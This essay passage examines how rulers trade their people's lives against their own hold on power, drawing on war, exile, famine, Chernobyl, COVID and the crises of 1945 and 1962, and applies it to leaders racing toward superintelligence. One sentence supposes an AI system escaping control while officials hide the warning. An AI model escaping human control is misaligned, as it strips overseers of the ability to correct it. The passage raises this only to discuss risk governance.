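George Downs and David Rocke called this problem "gambling for resurrection" in a 1994 article about war. Suppose a ruler is losing a war and knows he'll be overthrown if he makes peace now. If he fights on, he has a 20% chance of a victory that would save him and an 80% chance of a worse defeat. The worse defeat would kill many more of his people, but he would lose only the office he was going to lose anyway. He therefore fights on, even if peace would be far better for the country. The manager of a failing company can face the same temptation,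 since a wild investment might save his job and any further losses would fall on the creditors.

The argument holds only if the ruler's punishment is *truncated*, meaning it can't get much worse however badly the gamble goes. This is true of some leaders but not others. With the exit values above, a dictator who expects a coup whether he makes peace or loses the war gets 0.40 from peace and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.52 from fighting on, so he fights on. A prime minister who could retire normally after a modest defeat, but would be exposed to violent overthrow after a disastrous one, gets 0.77 from peace and the same 0.52 from fighting on, so she makes peace.

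Hein Goemans had applied this kind of reasoning to the First World War in his earlier book *War and Punishment* (2000). He later wrote that leaders in Germany and Russia kept fighting a war they knew they were losing because of what they expected to happen to them after they lost office, and that the chance of losing office couldn't by itself explain their decisions. This is plausible, but a single war provides only a few governments to compare, and the leaders had other reasons to fight on, such as what the enemy might demand.

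### Do threatened leaders gamble?

*Which Way Out?* is a broader test, in which Goemans followed each of his 2,130 leaders year by year. His *competing risks* model estimates the chances of regular and irregular removal separately. He used it to examine how each chance changed when a leader started an international crisis or war, and how it varied with the outcome.

International conflict had little effect on regular removals but a large effect on irregular ones. The table gives his estimates of the chance that a leader who came to power irregularly would be removed irregularly within five years. In the cases with a conflict, the leader starts it in his first year in office.

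| What happens in the first year | Autocrat | Leader of a mixed regime |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 21% | 33% |
| Starts a crisis and wins | 12% | 19% |
| Starts a crisis and loses | 24% | 37% |
| Starts a war and wins | 10% | 17% |
| Starts a war and loses | 43% | 62% |

A ruler who fears a coup seems to have more to gain than lose from a crisis short of war, because winning roughly halves the danger and losing adds only a few percentage points. One possible reason is that a conflict lets him send disloyal officers to the front. Goemans gives the example of Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, whose 1978 invasion of Tanzania began when he sent troops across the border to pursue mutineers from his own army.

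On these estimates, an autocrat would need about a two-thirds chance of winning for starting a war to be safer for him than staying at peace. Goemans concludes in a footnote that this refutes Downs and Rocke's assumption that defeat would not leave leaders worse off.

 

That conclusion may be too strong. The average autocrat in the data was not about to fall, so he had much more to lose from a defeat than a ruler who already faces an almost certain coup. The estimates don't separate out rulers in that position. Goemans says in the same paper that a gamble might be worth it for leaders who fear irregular removal.

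The estimates may also be biased because leaders choose when to start conflicts. If those who felt secure were readier to start them, the conflict wouldn't be what kept them in power. Goemans acknowledges this problem but doesn't model it. The benefit of winning a war is also statistically uncertain, much more so than the harm from losing one. Croco and Weeks, in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, object that earlier research ignored whether people blamed the leader for entering the war and whether the country's institutions made him vulnerable to removal. A leader who inherited a war might be able to end it more safely than the one who began it.

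Two later works examine the causes of conflict rather than its effects: a 2010 article by Alexandre Debs and Goemans, and Chiozza and Goemans's book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011). Geddes and colleagues cite both for the finding that dictators who fear punishment after losing power are more likely to start wars. The book also uses a competing risks model.

Researchers can't observe a dictator's fear directly, so they have to infer it from what happened to leaders in similar positions. Personalist dictators, for example, start more wars than other autocrats and also suffer worse fates. Fear of punishment could explain this, but so could having fewer colleagues who can stop them. The two explanations have different implications for AI. A guarantee of personal safety might restrain a frightened ruler, but it would do little to restrain one who was reckless because nobody dared to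 contradict him.

### Exile and guarantees of safety

Krcmaric reports in *I'll Be Back?* that exile has been the second most common fate of former leaders over the past 140 years. Foreign governments can persuade a ruler to leave office by offering a comfortable exile, which he calls a "golden parachute". Geddes and colleagues think that cutting aid might be enough to push a military or party regime towards democracy, but that a personalist dictator would probably also need an offer of safe exile.

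This recommendation rests on how often such dictators are punished, not on a comparison between rulers who were offered exile and rulers who weren't. A fair comparison would be hard to make because governments tend to offer exile to rulers who are already in trouble. Some evidence suggests that leniency helps the countries they leave. Goemans and colleagues found that democracies founded in the wave of transitions since the 1970s were more likely to fail if the former autocrat had been punished. But the punishment may not have caused the failure, since a violent transition could lead to both.

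A ruler also has to believe the offer, which is the problem Acemoglu and Robinson raised. Debs (2010) uses a formal model to show why an ousted ruler's successors might prefer to kill him. He can't commit to refraining from violence later, so the more capable of violence he is, the more likely they are to kill him. Exile separates him from his troops, which should reassure his successors somewhat, but exiled rulers do sometimes return to power.

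Some dictators get better protection by shaping the democracy that follows them, for instance by leaving the army with a lasting say in politics. Augusto Pinochet of Chile remained head of the army for eight years after he gave up the presidency, and then became a senator for life. This protected him at home, but in October 1998 British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant. Although Britain eventually let him go home, the arrest showed other former rulers that an amnesty in their own country might not protect them abroad.

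Exile also became less reliable. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted refuge in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria gave him up in 2006 and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. A ruler who has committed atrocities now has to consider whether his hosts, and the government that follows them, will keep their word. International prosecution may discourage some atrocities, but it makes leaving office less attractive, especially for rulers who have already committed them.

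Bashar al-Assad fought a civil war for more than 13 years rather than give up power in Syria, and fled to Moscow only in December 2024, as rebels took Damascus. His flight suggests that he preferred exile to a likely death, which would put his exit value above 0, but it isn't evidence that he would have left earlier to spare his people.

The other case is Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Krcmaric quotes John Bolton, then the American national security adviser, who hoped that Maduro would take "a long, quiet retirement" on a distant beach. Maduro stayed in power for several more years, until American forces seized him in January 2026 and took him to New York to face trial. As with other refusals, his reasons are hard to judge from outside.

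Even a reliable offer of exile might not change much. With the values used above, replacing the dictator's uncertain fate with guaranteed exile would raise his exit value from 0.40 to 0.50 and his acceptable risk from 17% to 20%. But if exile were as good as a safe retirement at home, his acceptable risk would reach 50%.

Governments normally offer a ruler exile so that he will leave. With an AI agreement, they would want him to sign and stay to carry it out, and he would need refuge only if signing led to a coup. They would have to promise to take him in at some unknown date, perhaps after the officials who made the promise had left office.

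### Gambles that could kill the leader

Leaders who start or prolong wars mostly risk other people's lives. They often expect to survive a defeat, and judging by the records, many of them are right. Human extinction would kill the leader too, so his personal losses would no longer be limited in the same way. We can't infer from the statistics on war how much this would change his behaviour, because none of these leaders was choosing whether to risk everyone's death by building superintelligence.

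The model gives a rough idea of how a ruler who cared only about himself might reason. Suppose he is certain to lose power unless he races to superintelligence. Racing gives him a probability w of staying in power and a probability p of dying in a catastrophe, and otherwise he falls as expected. Racing is then worth w + (1 − w − p)v, compared with v if he doesn't race, so he races if

w > pv/(1 − v)

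In the war example, a dictator who would fall anyway should accept any chance of victory. If the race carries a 10% chance of extinction, a dictator with an exit value of 0.40 needs at least a 7% chance that the race will keep him in office. An elected leader with an exit value of 0.77 needs about a 33% chance. The risk of dying in the catastrophe therefore makes both leaders more cautious, but the dictator might still risk everyone's life for a fairly small chance of keeping his office.

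## Famines, disasters and epidemics under different governments

Famines, natural disasters and epidemics also provide evidence about how rulers weigh lives against power. Famine alone killed around 70 million people in the twentieth century, and governments could have prevented many of these deaths. Even if authoritarian rulers knowingly let their people die in order to stay in office, that wouldn't settle how they would treat a danger from AI. The rulers themselves were hardly ever at risk, so what their behavior implies about AI depends on why they let others die.

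### Two theories of neglect and protection

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues presented in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), attributes neglect to the number of supporters a leader needs. The *selectorate* is everyone from whom a leader could form a winning coalition, such as all adult citizens in a democracy or the senior officers in a military junta. To stay in power, the leader has to make each member of the coalition prefer him to his rivals. He can do this with private rewards, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods, such as flood defences.

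Suppose a country has a million people and its leader has $10 million to spend on keeping his supporters loyal. He could build flood defences worth $50 to every citizen, or he could give his supporters the money. If he depends on 1,000 supporters, each would get $10,000 in cash, so he hands out the money, even though the defences are worth five times what they cost. If he depends on 500,000 supporters, each would get only $20, so he builds the defences. Building them becomes the better choice above 200,000 supporters, when each would get less than $50 in cash.

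Members of a small coalition also have a reason to stay loyal to a leader they dislike. A challenger might promise them more, but once in power he could replace them with his own friends.

The economist Mancur Olson was more optimistic about dictators. In a 1993 article, he compared rulers to bandits. A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who expects to rob the same people for years has a reason to keep them alive and productive. Olson called a ruler's stake in the country's output an *encompassing interest*. If a ruler taxes national income at 40%, a disaster that destroys $100 million of output costs him $40 million, so he would pay up to that much to prevent it.

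Olson and Martin McGuire showed in 1996 that a democratic majority usually has a larger stake, because its members earn incomes as well as collecting taxes. If the majority earns 60% of national income and taxes everyone at 25% for its own benefit, the same disaster costs it $70 million. A dictator who expects to fall next year has almost no stake and behaves like the passing bandit. Even a secure dictator has no financial reason to save people who consume more than they produce.

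The two theories differ on whether a secure dictator with few supporters would neglect the public or protect it up to a point, but they differ much less about a danger that would kill everyone. The flood defences were worth only $50 to a supporter because he probably lived on high ground. If he could not escape the danger, he might value protection at $100,000, and a leader with 1,000 supporters would then do better to provide it than to hand out cash. Only a leader with fewer than 100 supporters would still prefer to hand out cash. Olson's ruler would lose all his future revenue along with his life, so he should be willing to pay a great deal for protection.

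In both examples, though, protection costs only money, while a ruler who enters an AI agreement might lose the loyalty of his generals. Everyone involved in the examples is also assumed to know about the danger.

### Whether deaths unseat leaders

Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, compared annual deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Either theory could explain why democracies had fewer deaths.

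Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, tested the selectorate explanation more directly by examining how disasters affect leaders' hold on power. They combined an international disaster database with Archigos records of when leaders lost power, and followed 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004. Their model estimates separate effects for the number of disasters in a year and the number of people killed, and allows each effect to differ between autocracies and democracies.

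Five disasters in a year, with no deaths, raised an autocrat's risk of removal by about 20% and lowered a democratic leader's by about 7%. If 10,000 people also died, the democratic leader's risk nearly doubled, while the autocrat's hardly changed. Quiroz Flores and Smith conclude that voters punish leaders who fail to protect them, but may reward those who handle a disaster well. An autocrat has more to fear from the survivors, because a disaster can bring large numbers of angry people together in camps, where protests are easier to organise, and can weaken the police at the same time.

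Quiroz Flores and Smith give the example of Cyclone Nargis, which left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Burma in 2008. The ruling generals made no effort to evacuate people beforehand, and within a week the army was forcing survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. "Dead people cannot revolt," they write. This is an inference about the generals' motives. The generals were also motivated by fear of foreign interference, and kept most foreign aid workers out of the worst-hit area for about three weeks.

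The finding about deaths is uncertain. The estimate for autocrats is so imprecise that 10,000 deaths could plausibly have halved their risk of removal or doubled it. The effect of deaths does not differ statistically significantly between autocracies and democracies, although the effect of disasters does. Death tolls that high occurred in only about 0.2% of the yearly records for democracies, so the near-doubling for democracies is largely extrapolated from smaller disasters. Autocracies may also under-report deaths, which would make any effect harder to detect.

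Still, these results provide no evidence that mass death seriously threatens an autocrat's hold on power, so an autocrat who protects his people probably does so for some other reason.

### Famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that elections and public criticism give a government reasons to prevent famine, while a free press tells it where people are going hungry. His main example was India, where a famine in Bengal killed two to three million people in 1943 under British rule, but no famine on that scale occurred after independence.

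Critics have looked for exceptions to Sen's claim. The political scientist Olivier Rubin examined the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all of which suffered severe food crises under elected governments. Sen's defenders can reply that these crises killed far fewer people than the great famines, or that Malawi and Niger were not functioning democracies. The second reply risks making the claim true by definition. Dictatorship alone also can't explain a famine, because most dictatorships get through most years without one.

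Sen himself pointed out a more important limit, which is that Indian voters and newspapers noticed famines but had grown used to chronic hunger. In 1989 he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than China's great famine had caused.

Voters are also poor at rewarding prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after disasters but not for spending on preparation, even though the two researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters can hold leaders accountable for deaths only if there is a later election, and there wouldn't be one after human extinction.

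### The Great Leap famine

More than 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in centrally planned economies, by far the most in China. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country and reorganise farming into large communes. The state controlled all food production and distribution. It banned private grain stores, fed peasants in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving elsewhere. When the kitchens ran out of food, people tried to flee to the cities, but militiamen arrested and beat many of them on the way, as the London Review of Books' essay on *Tombstone* describes.

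Estimates of the deaths in China's famine between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million, or roughly 2.5% to 7% of the population. They vary because the records are poor and researchers have to decide how many people would have died anyway. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* treats two recent estimates as equally plausible: 35 million, by the journalist Yang Jisheng, and 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter.

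China had enough food to prevent most of the deaths in its 1959-1961 famine. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculated that people needed about 800 calories a day on average to stay alive, and 1,870 to do heavy work and keep children healthy. After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,330 calories per person per day. The famine therefore happened because some villages had far less than others. They also found that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years.

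They explain this by the way the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, using past harvests, and tried to leave peasants just enough to work hard. An invented example shows how this could starve the more productive region. Suppose people need 40 units of grain to survive and 80 to work, and the state plans to take everything above 80:

| Region | Expected harvest per person | Quota | Actual harvest (30% lower) | Left after the quota |
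|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | 150 | 70 | 105 | 35 |
| Poor | 100 | 20 | 70 | 50 |

People starve in the productive region but not in the poor one, although dividing the remaining food equally would have kept everyone alive. Meng and colleagues estimate that this rigid system explains 32–43% of the famine deaths.

The system only partly fits Olson's theory. The government meant to keep its peasants productive, as a ruler with an encompassing interest would, but its quotas left many of them too weak to farm. The next harvest fell again, which did the government itself considerable harm.

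During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials had reasons to take too much grain from farmers. The party had recently purged people it labelled rightists, and an official who reported a poor harvest might look like one. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) tried to measure the effect of ambition by comparing provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who had no vote and stood to gain more from promotion. Excess grain procurement was about 3% higher under the alternates, and Kung and Chen concluded that political rank explained about 17% of the excess death rate.

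That figure is no longer safe to use. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the article, warned that errors in it may make the core findings unreliable and that the original data were unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) used a different method, comparing officials just above and just below the line between alternate and full membership. The gap in procurement between them was three times the gap between all alternates and all full members. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so presumably few leaders were close to the line. Ambition probably made the famine worse, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

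Mao had heard about the suffering well before the famine was at its worst. In *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), the political scientist Thomas Bernstein describes how, in late 1958, Mao condemned the overwork and starvation of peasants. Mao recognised that officials' fear of being called rightists was a major cause, and he demanded improvements, but he would not accept that only abandoning the Great Leap Forward could solve the problem.

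In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward at a party meeting at Lushan. Mao took this as a personal attack, dismissed Peng and revived the Leap with a harsh new campaign against rightists. That autumn the state collected a record share of a much smaller harvest, and deaths peaked the following spring. The state did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960. A review of Dikötter's book in the New York Review of Books calls the investigation teams that Beijing sent to the villages "belated attempts" to find out what was happening.

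Historians disagree about how deliberate the deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine were. Dikötter argues in *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book, that Mao and other senior leaders were willing to condone millions of deaths. He also estimates that two to three million of the victims were beaten or tortured to death or buried alive. The most notorious evidence is Mao's remark at a meeting in March 1959 that when food was short it was "better to let half the people die" so that the others could eat. The historian Anthony Garnaut argues that Mao was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) uses county records to dispute that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the leadership, though he agrees that their zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths.

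The government had another option. It eventually ended the famine by importing grain and running down 30 million tons of reserves. At the more generous ration of 1,870 calories a day, those reserves could have fed more than 150 million people for a year, if the tonnage figure is accurate and lorries and trains could have delivered the grain. Releasing even a small part of it in early 1960 would have saved many lives.

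It is harder to say that Mao let people die to stay in power. After Lushan, a retreat from the Leap would have vindicated Peng, and Mao may have feared for his authority. But he may also have still believed in the Leap, or disbelieved the reports of famine. When the government finally retreated, it blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and allowed peasants to punish some of those officials. Mao lost prestige within the party but remained its chairman until he died in 1976, so he could probably have stopped the famine a year earlier without losing power.

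### How bad news gets lost

Subordinates who fear punishment hide bad news, so a leader may never learn that there is a choice to make. Several levels of officials stood between a Chinese village and Beijing in 1959. If each of five levels raised the reported harvest by 10%, the figure that reached Beijing would be 61% too high. If each level had a 70% chance of passing on a warning, the warning would have a 17% chance of reaching Beijing.

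A leader can be partly to blame for his own ignorance. The central government later accused local officials of deceiving it about the harvest, but Mao had given them reason to lie by punishing people at Lushan for telling the truth. An autocrat who punishes critics is somewhat safer from rivals but less able to find out about other dangers.

A reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The plant's managers at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact, partly because their instruments could not register the true level of radiation. Buses began to evacuate the nearest town only about 36 hours after the explosion. The government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The secrecy had begun long before the accident. Soviet designers knew that inserting the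 control rods could cause a power surge in this type of reactor, but had not made the danger clear to its operators.

On 1 May 1986 the Ukrainian leadership went ahead with a parade in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres from the Chernobyl plant. Ukraine's party leader, Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, reportedly brought his grandson and told an official that Moscow had threatened to expel him from the party if he mishandled the event. If this is true, he either thought the radiation was harmless or put his position ahead of his grandson's health.

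The Soviet leadership acted on a large scale once it understood what had happened at Chernobyl. It evacuated more than 100,000 people in 1986 and sent hundreds of thousands of workers to contain the damage. Mikhail Gorbachev later called the accident "perhaps the real cause" of the Soviet Union's collapse. He may have exaggerated, but his government would have had good reason to prefer an early warning, even if it cared only about keeping power.

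Democracies have a version of this problem too. Three months before Chernobyl, the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. But a public inquiry published his findings, and Soviet investigators could not have counted on theirs being published.

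**Epidemics** have tested whether an authoritarian government can stop its officials from hiding bad news. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Chinese officials hid patients in Beijing's military hospitals until a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the concealment. The government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and later built an online system that let hospitals report outbreaks directly to national officials.

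China's disease-reporting system failed when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. According to a New York Times investigation, local health officials kept early cases out of the system, and national officials learned of the outbreak from documents leaked online. Police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. National officials also delayed. The Associated Press reported that national health officials privately recognised a likely pandemic on 14 January 2020, six days before Xi Jinping warned the public.

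A new reporting system can carry information past frightened officials only if officials are willing to use it. The same would be true of AI. An engineer might see evidence that a system was escaping control, but the managers and ministers between the engineer and the head of state could all lose money or a promotion by passing it on. In the one-leader model, if officials persuaded a ruler that a 10% danger was only 1%, his q* would fall to a tenth of its previous value.

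### China's exit from zero-COVID

Once the Chinese government had admitted the danger of COVID, it went further than most democracies to prevent deaths. For nearly three years, it used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to end every outbreak, under a policy known as zero-COVID. In the spring of 2022 it confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months, which badly hurt the economy and strained the public's patience. Selectorate theory doesn't readily explain why a leader with a fairly small coalition would do this. One possible reason is that Xi had presented low deaths as proof that China's system was better than the West's, so a large outbreak would have damaged him politically.

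The Chinese government loosened some of its Covid rules on 11 November 2022, but cases kept rising. Later that month a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi. Many residents blamed the lockdown for trapping the victims, and protests spread to cities across the country. Some protesters called for Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions.

The Chinese government had prepared badly. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and the authorities had never approved the most effective foreign vaccines for general use. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. One team of researchers used infection surveys and earlier death rates to estimate 1.4 million deaths between December and February. Another used internet searches and obituaries from Chinese universities to estimate 1.9 million extra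 deaths among adults over 30 in the first two months. Even on these estimates, China had lost a smaller share of its population than the United States had.

China's government may have chosen to let more than a million people die rather than face more protests, but it might have ended zero-COVID that winter even if nobody had protested. It lifted the restrictions soon after the protests, and a government that cared only about deaths would have vaccinated more old people first. However, the Omicron variant was spreading so fast that the restrictions may have been about to fail anyway, and local governments were running out of money to enforce them. Xi also reportedly told European officials that Omicron was less deadly, which made it easier to relax the rules.

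The episode suggests that an authoritarian government may find a burdensome protective measure hard to maintain, even one it has publicly championed. A moratorium on superintelligence would have to last much longer than three years, but it would probably be easier to live with than a lockdown because most people could go about their lives as usual.

### When the leadership is exposed

In nearly all these cases the people in charge were fairly safe. China's leaders did not starve in 1960, and in 2022 they could count on the best hospitals. In the one-leader model, a famine that kills 5% of the population but can't kill the ruler has a p of 0, so a ruler who cares only about himself would not risk his office at all to stop it. He would accept some risk to his office to avert an AI catastrophe that could kill him too. A ruler's callousness towards peasants is therefore poor evidence that he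 would gamble with his own life.

Quiroz Flores (2015) came closer to testing what happens when the leadership is in danger, by counting countries' sea-level stations, which help to warn of tsunamis and storm surges. Democracies had installed more of them, but governments of all kinds installed more if the capital was near the coast, where the sea could reach members of the ruling coalition. Selectorate theory predicts this for a danger that supporters share. Burma's generals, by contrast, had moved their capital from Rangoon to a site about 300 kilometres inland roughly two years before Nargis, so the cyclone did not threaten the seat of government.

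The study supports the idea that autocrats protect themselves and their supporters, although countries with coastal capitals may also have more ports and ships, which would give them other reasons to measure the sea. It can't show how much power autocrats would give up for that protection, because sea-level stations are cheap and installing one doesn't put a dictator's power at risk.

Even a danger to the leadership doesn't guarantee a quick response. When COVID-19 reached Iran in February 2020, the deputy health minister, visibly ill, denied at a press conference that the government was hiding the scale of the outbreak. He tested positive the next day. By early March the virus had infected 23 of the 290 members of parliament and killed an adviser to the supreme leader. The government still kept the shrines in Qom, the centre of the outbreak, open until mid-March. It was reluctant to anger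 the clergy and religious conservatives it depended on. By the time its own members began to fall ill, the virus had already spread across the country.

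## Leaders who faced the destruction of their country

A few rulers have had to choose what to do when both they and their whole country were in danger. Their cases are closer to the choice that AI might pose than a famine that doesn't threaten the ruler. For each ruler, we can ask what danger he believed in, what he would have had to give up for safety, what he chose, and why. His reasons are usually the hardest to establish, because most of the people who left records had reputations to protect.

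### Japan, August 1945

By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy, and American bombers were burning its cities. In June its leaders approved a plan to make the expected invasion so bloody that the Americans would offer better terms than unconditional surrender. They did so despite a forecast in staff papers for the same meeting that a food shortage would put much of the population in mortal danger over the coming year (Richard Frank, *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*).

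On 6 August an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. On 9 August the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria, a second atomic bomb hit Nagasaki, and the six men of the Supreme War Council met to discuss surrender. All of them wanted to preserve the imperial institution, and the foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, wanted to make that the only condition of surrender. The army minister, Anami Korechika, and the two chiefs of staff also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid occupation. These three extra conditions would have protected the army's officers, many of whom could otherwise expect to be tried by foreign judges.

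Anami seems to have held out despite understanding the danger. That afternoon he told the cabinet that the Americans might have a hundred atomic bombs and that the next one might fall on Tokyo, but he still insisted on all four conditions. (According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the Americans were planning to use their next bomb some time after 17 August.) The deputy chief of the army staff, Kawabe Torashiro, went further in his diary that night, writing of his determination to "have the entire Japanese people perish with the homeland as their deathbed pillow" (quoted in Hasegawa 2007, *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*). A day later, after the emperor had decided otherwise, Kawabe wrote that everything was over and gave up the idea.

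The government could act only by unanimous agreement, so the prime minister asked Emperor Hirohito to break the deadlock. On the night of 9–10 August, Hirohito sided with those who wanted to surrender on the single condition that the monarchy survive, although Anami had hinted at civil war. But the offer sent to the Allies also required them to leave intact the emperor's "prerogatives" as sovereign ruler, which Frank reads as a demand for a veto over the occupation's reforms. The Americans replied that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander. Anami called this unacceptable, and on 14 August Hirohito overruled him again.

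That night a group of army officers seized the palace and searched for the recording of Hirohito's surrender broadcast. They failed because Anami and the other senior generals wouldn't join them. Anami killed himself the next morning. Commanders in China and South-East Asia had announced that they would disobey an order to surrender, and the government couldn't be sure they would obey until several days later.

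Hirohito therefore ran a real risk of a coup to end the war. His reasons are less clear. His adviser Kido Koichi later recalled him saying on 7 August that the war must end regardless of his own safety. Hasegawa distrusts this account because Kido worked hard to create the image of a benevolent emperor, and because Hirohito's chief worry a week earlier had been for his dynasty's sacred treasures. Hirohito's biographer Herbert Bix, quoted by the National Security Archive, thinks his main motive was to save "a politically empowered throne with himself on it".

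Historians also disagree about whether the Soviet invasion or the atomic bombs did more to make Japan surrender. Hasegawa thinks it was the invasion, since it ended the leaders' hope that Moscow would broker a peace. The war council had not met in the three days after Hiroshima, but it met within hours of the Soviet attack. Frank gives more weight to the bombs, and also points to the leaders' fear of revolution at home, which both sides of the argument tend to neglect. On 12 August the navy minister, Yonai Mitsumasa, privately called the bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods", because they let the government stop fighting without admitting that it was afraid of its own people. Hirohito also referred repeatedly to the situation at home.

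Hasegawa and Frank disagree less than they seem to about what Japan's leaders were willing to give up. Hasegawa thinks the whole ruling group was prepared to sacrifice millions more lives to preserve the imperial order, and that the bombs worried the emperor's circle mainly because the devastation might set off a popular revolt. If so, Hirohito surrendered at least partly because fighting on had become a greater threat to his throne than surrendering, and we can't infer that he would have given up the throne to save the country.

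Japan's leaders delayed surrender for four days in a hopeless war to try to protect the emperor's powers. Hasegawa argues that if the American reply had promised a constitutional monarchy, Japan might have surrendered on 11 or 12 August. A credible guarantee about what would follow surrender might have saved lives. The Americans would have given up little by offering one, since they let Hirohito keep his throne anyway, and he reigned without his former powers until 1989.

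### Germany, March 1945

By March 1945 Germany had clearly lost the war. Surrender would have spared the country weeks of fighting, but it offered Hitler almost nothing, because he could expect the Allies to execute him. On 19 March he ordered the army and the regional party leaders to destroy all transport, communications, industry and supplies that the enemy might use. The order's stated purpose was military, and it did not mention punishing Germans.

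The evidence for a darker motive comes from Albert Speer, the armaments minister. *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*, in German History in Documents and Images, reprints Speer's letter of 29 March to Hitler about a conversation they had just before the order. If Speer had understood him correctly, Hitler had said that if the war was lost, the nation was too, and that there was no need to preserve what people would need for even a primitive existence. According to the letter, Hitler also said that the future belonged to "the stronger eastern nation" and that the Germans who survived would be the less valuable ones, because the good ones were dead.

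The collection's editors conclude that Hitler meant to destroy the population as a punishment for its defeat. Their conclusion rests heavily on Speer's word. Speer is unlikely to have invented the conversation, because he described it at the time in a letter to Hitler himself. But he was also arguing against Hitler's order, and he later used the letter in his defence at Nuremberg, where he escaped a death sentence.

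The order makes little sense as a gamble to stay in power, because blowing up bridges and factories might have slowed the Allies but couldn't have saved Hitler. In the one-leader model, a ruler who is certain to fall and die has no selfish reason to care what happens to his country afterwards. If Speer's account is right, Hitler did care, and he wanted it ruined. That preference is worse than indifference, and a model of purely self-interested rulers leaves it out.

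Most of the planned destruction never took place. Speer got his own ministry put in charge of the demolitions and then, together with army officers and administrators, blocked many of them. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* notes that Hitler had lost so much power by then that he had to accept open insubordination. His subordinates had different incentives, because many of them expected to go on living in Germany.

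That check worked because the order required thousands of people to do something drastic to their own towns. A ruler who wanted to continue a dangerous AI project would need much less help, because his engineers would only have to keep doing their usual work.

### Castro and Khrushchev, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly to deter an American invasion. The United States discovered them in October, blockaded the island and demanded their removal. On 26 October Fidel Castro wrote to Nikita Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, more likely air strikes than an invasion. If the Americans did invade to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them use nuclear weapons first. He said an invasion would be "the moment to eliminate this danger forever", in the JFK Library's translation.

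People have argued ever since about whether Castro was asking for a pre-emptive strike. When Cuba released the letter in 1990, Deseret News' *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S* (1990) concluded that he was not, because he had recommended nuclear weapons only in response to an invasion. But the Americans could have invaded with conventional weapons, so he was still advising the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons first. According to Blight and Lang's *Dark Beyond Darkness* (2018), when the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, asked him directly whether he meant that, Castro answered that "under certain circumstances" they should forestall the enemy.

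On 31 October 1962, Castro told Khrushchev that Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them but had not asked Khrushchev to give way. According to dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, Castro said at a conference in Havana thirty years later that Cubans had been resigned to disappearing, and that he "could not conceive of any retreat".

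Few rulers have come as close as Castro did to saying that they preferred destruction to defeat. But he didn't control the missiles, and he thought an invasion of Cuba would lead to nuclear war whatever he advised, so to him the only open question was who would strike first. He also didn't believe a retreat would make Cuba safe, because he didn't trust American promises.

Castro was wrong about what he would lose by retreating. The missiles left, the Americans didn't invade, and he ruled Cuba for more than four decades afterwards. In 2010, the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked Castro, then 84, about his advice to Khrushchev. "It wasn't worth it all," he said, according to AFP's *Castro regrets moves in 1962 missile crisis* (2010). His case illustrates how a leader can refuse a safe course because he greatly overestimates what he will lose by taking it, though his hindsight doesn't show how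 he would have chosen in 1962 with better information.

On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Two days later, he answered Castro's letter, writing that a first strike would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned first, and that communists didn't fight imperialism in order to die.

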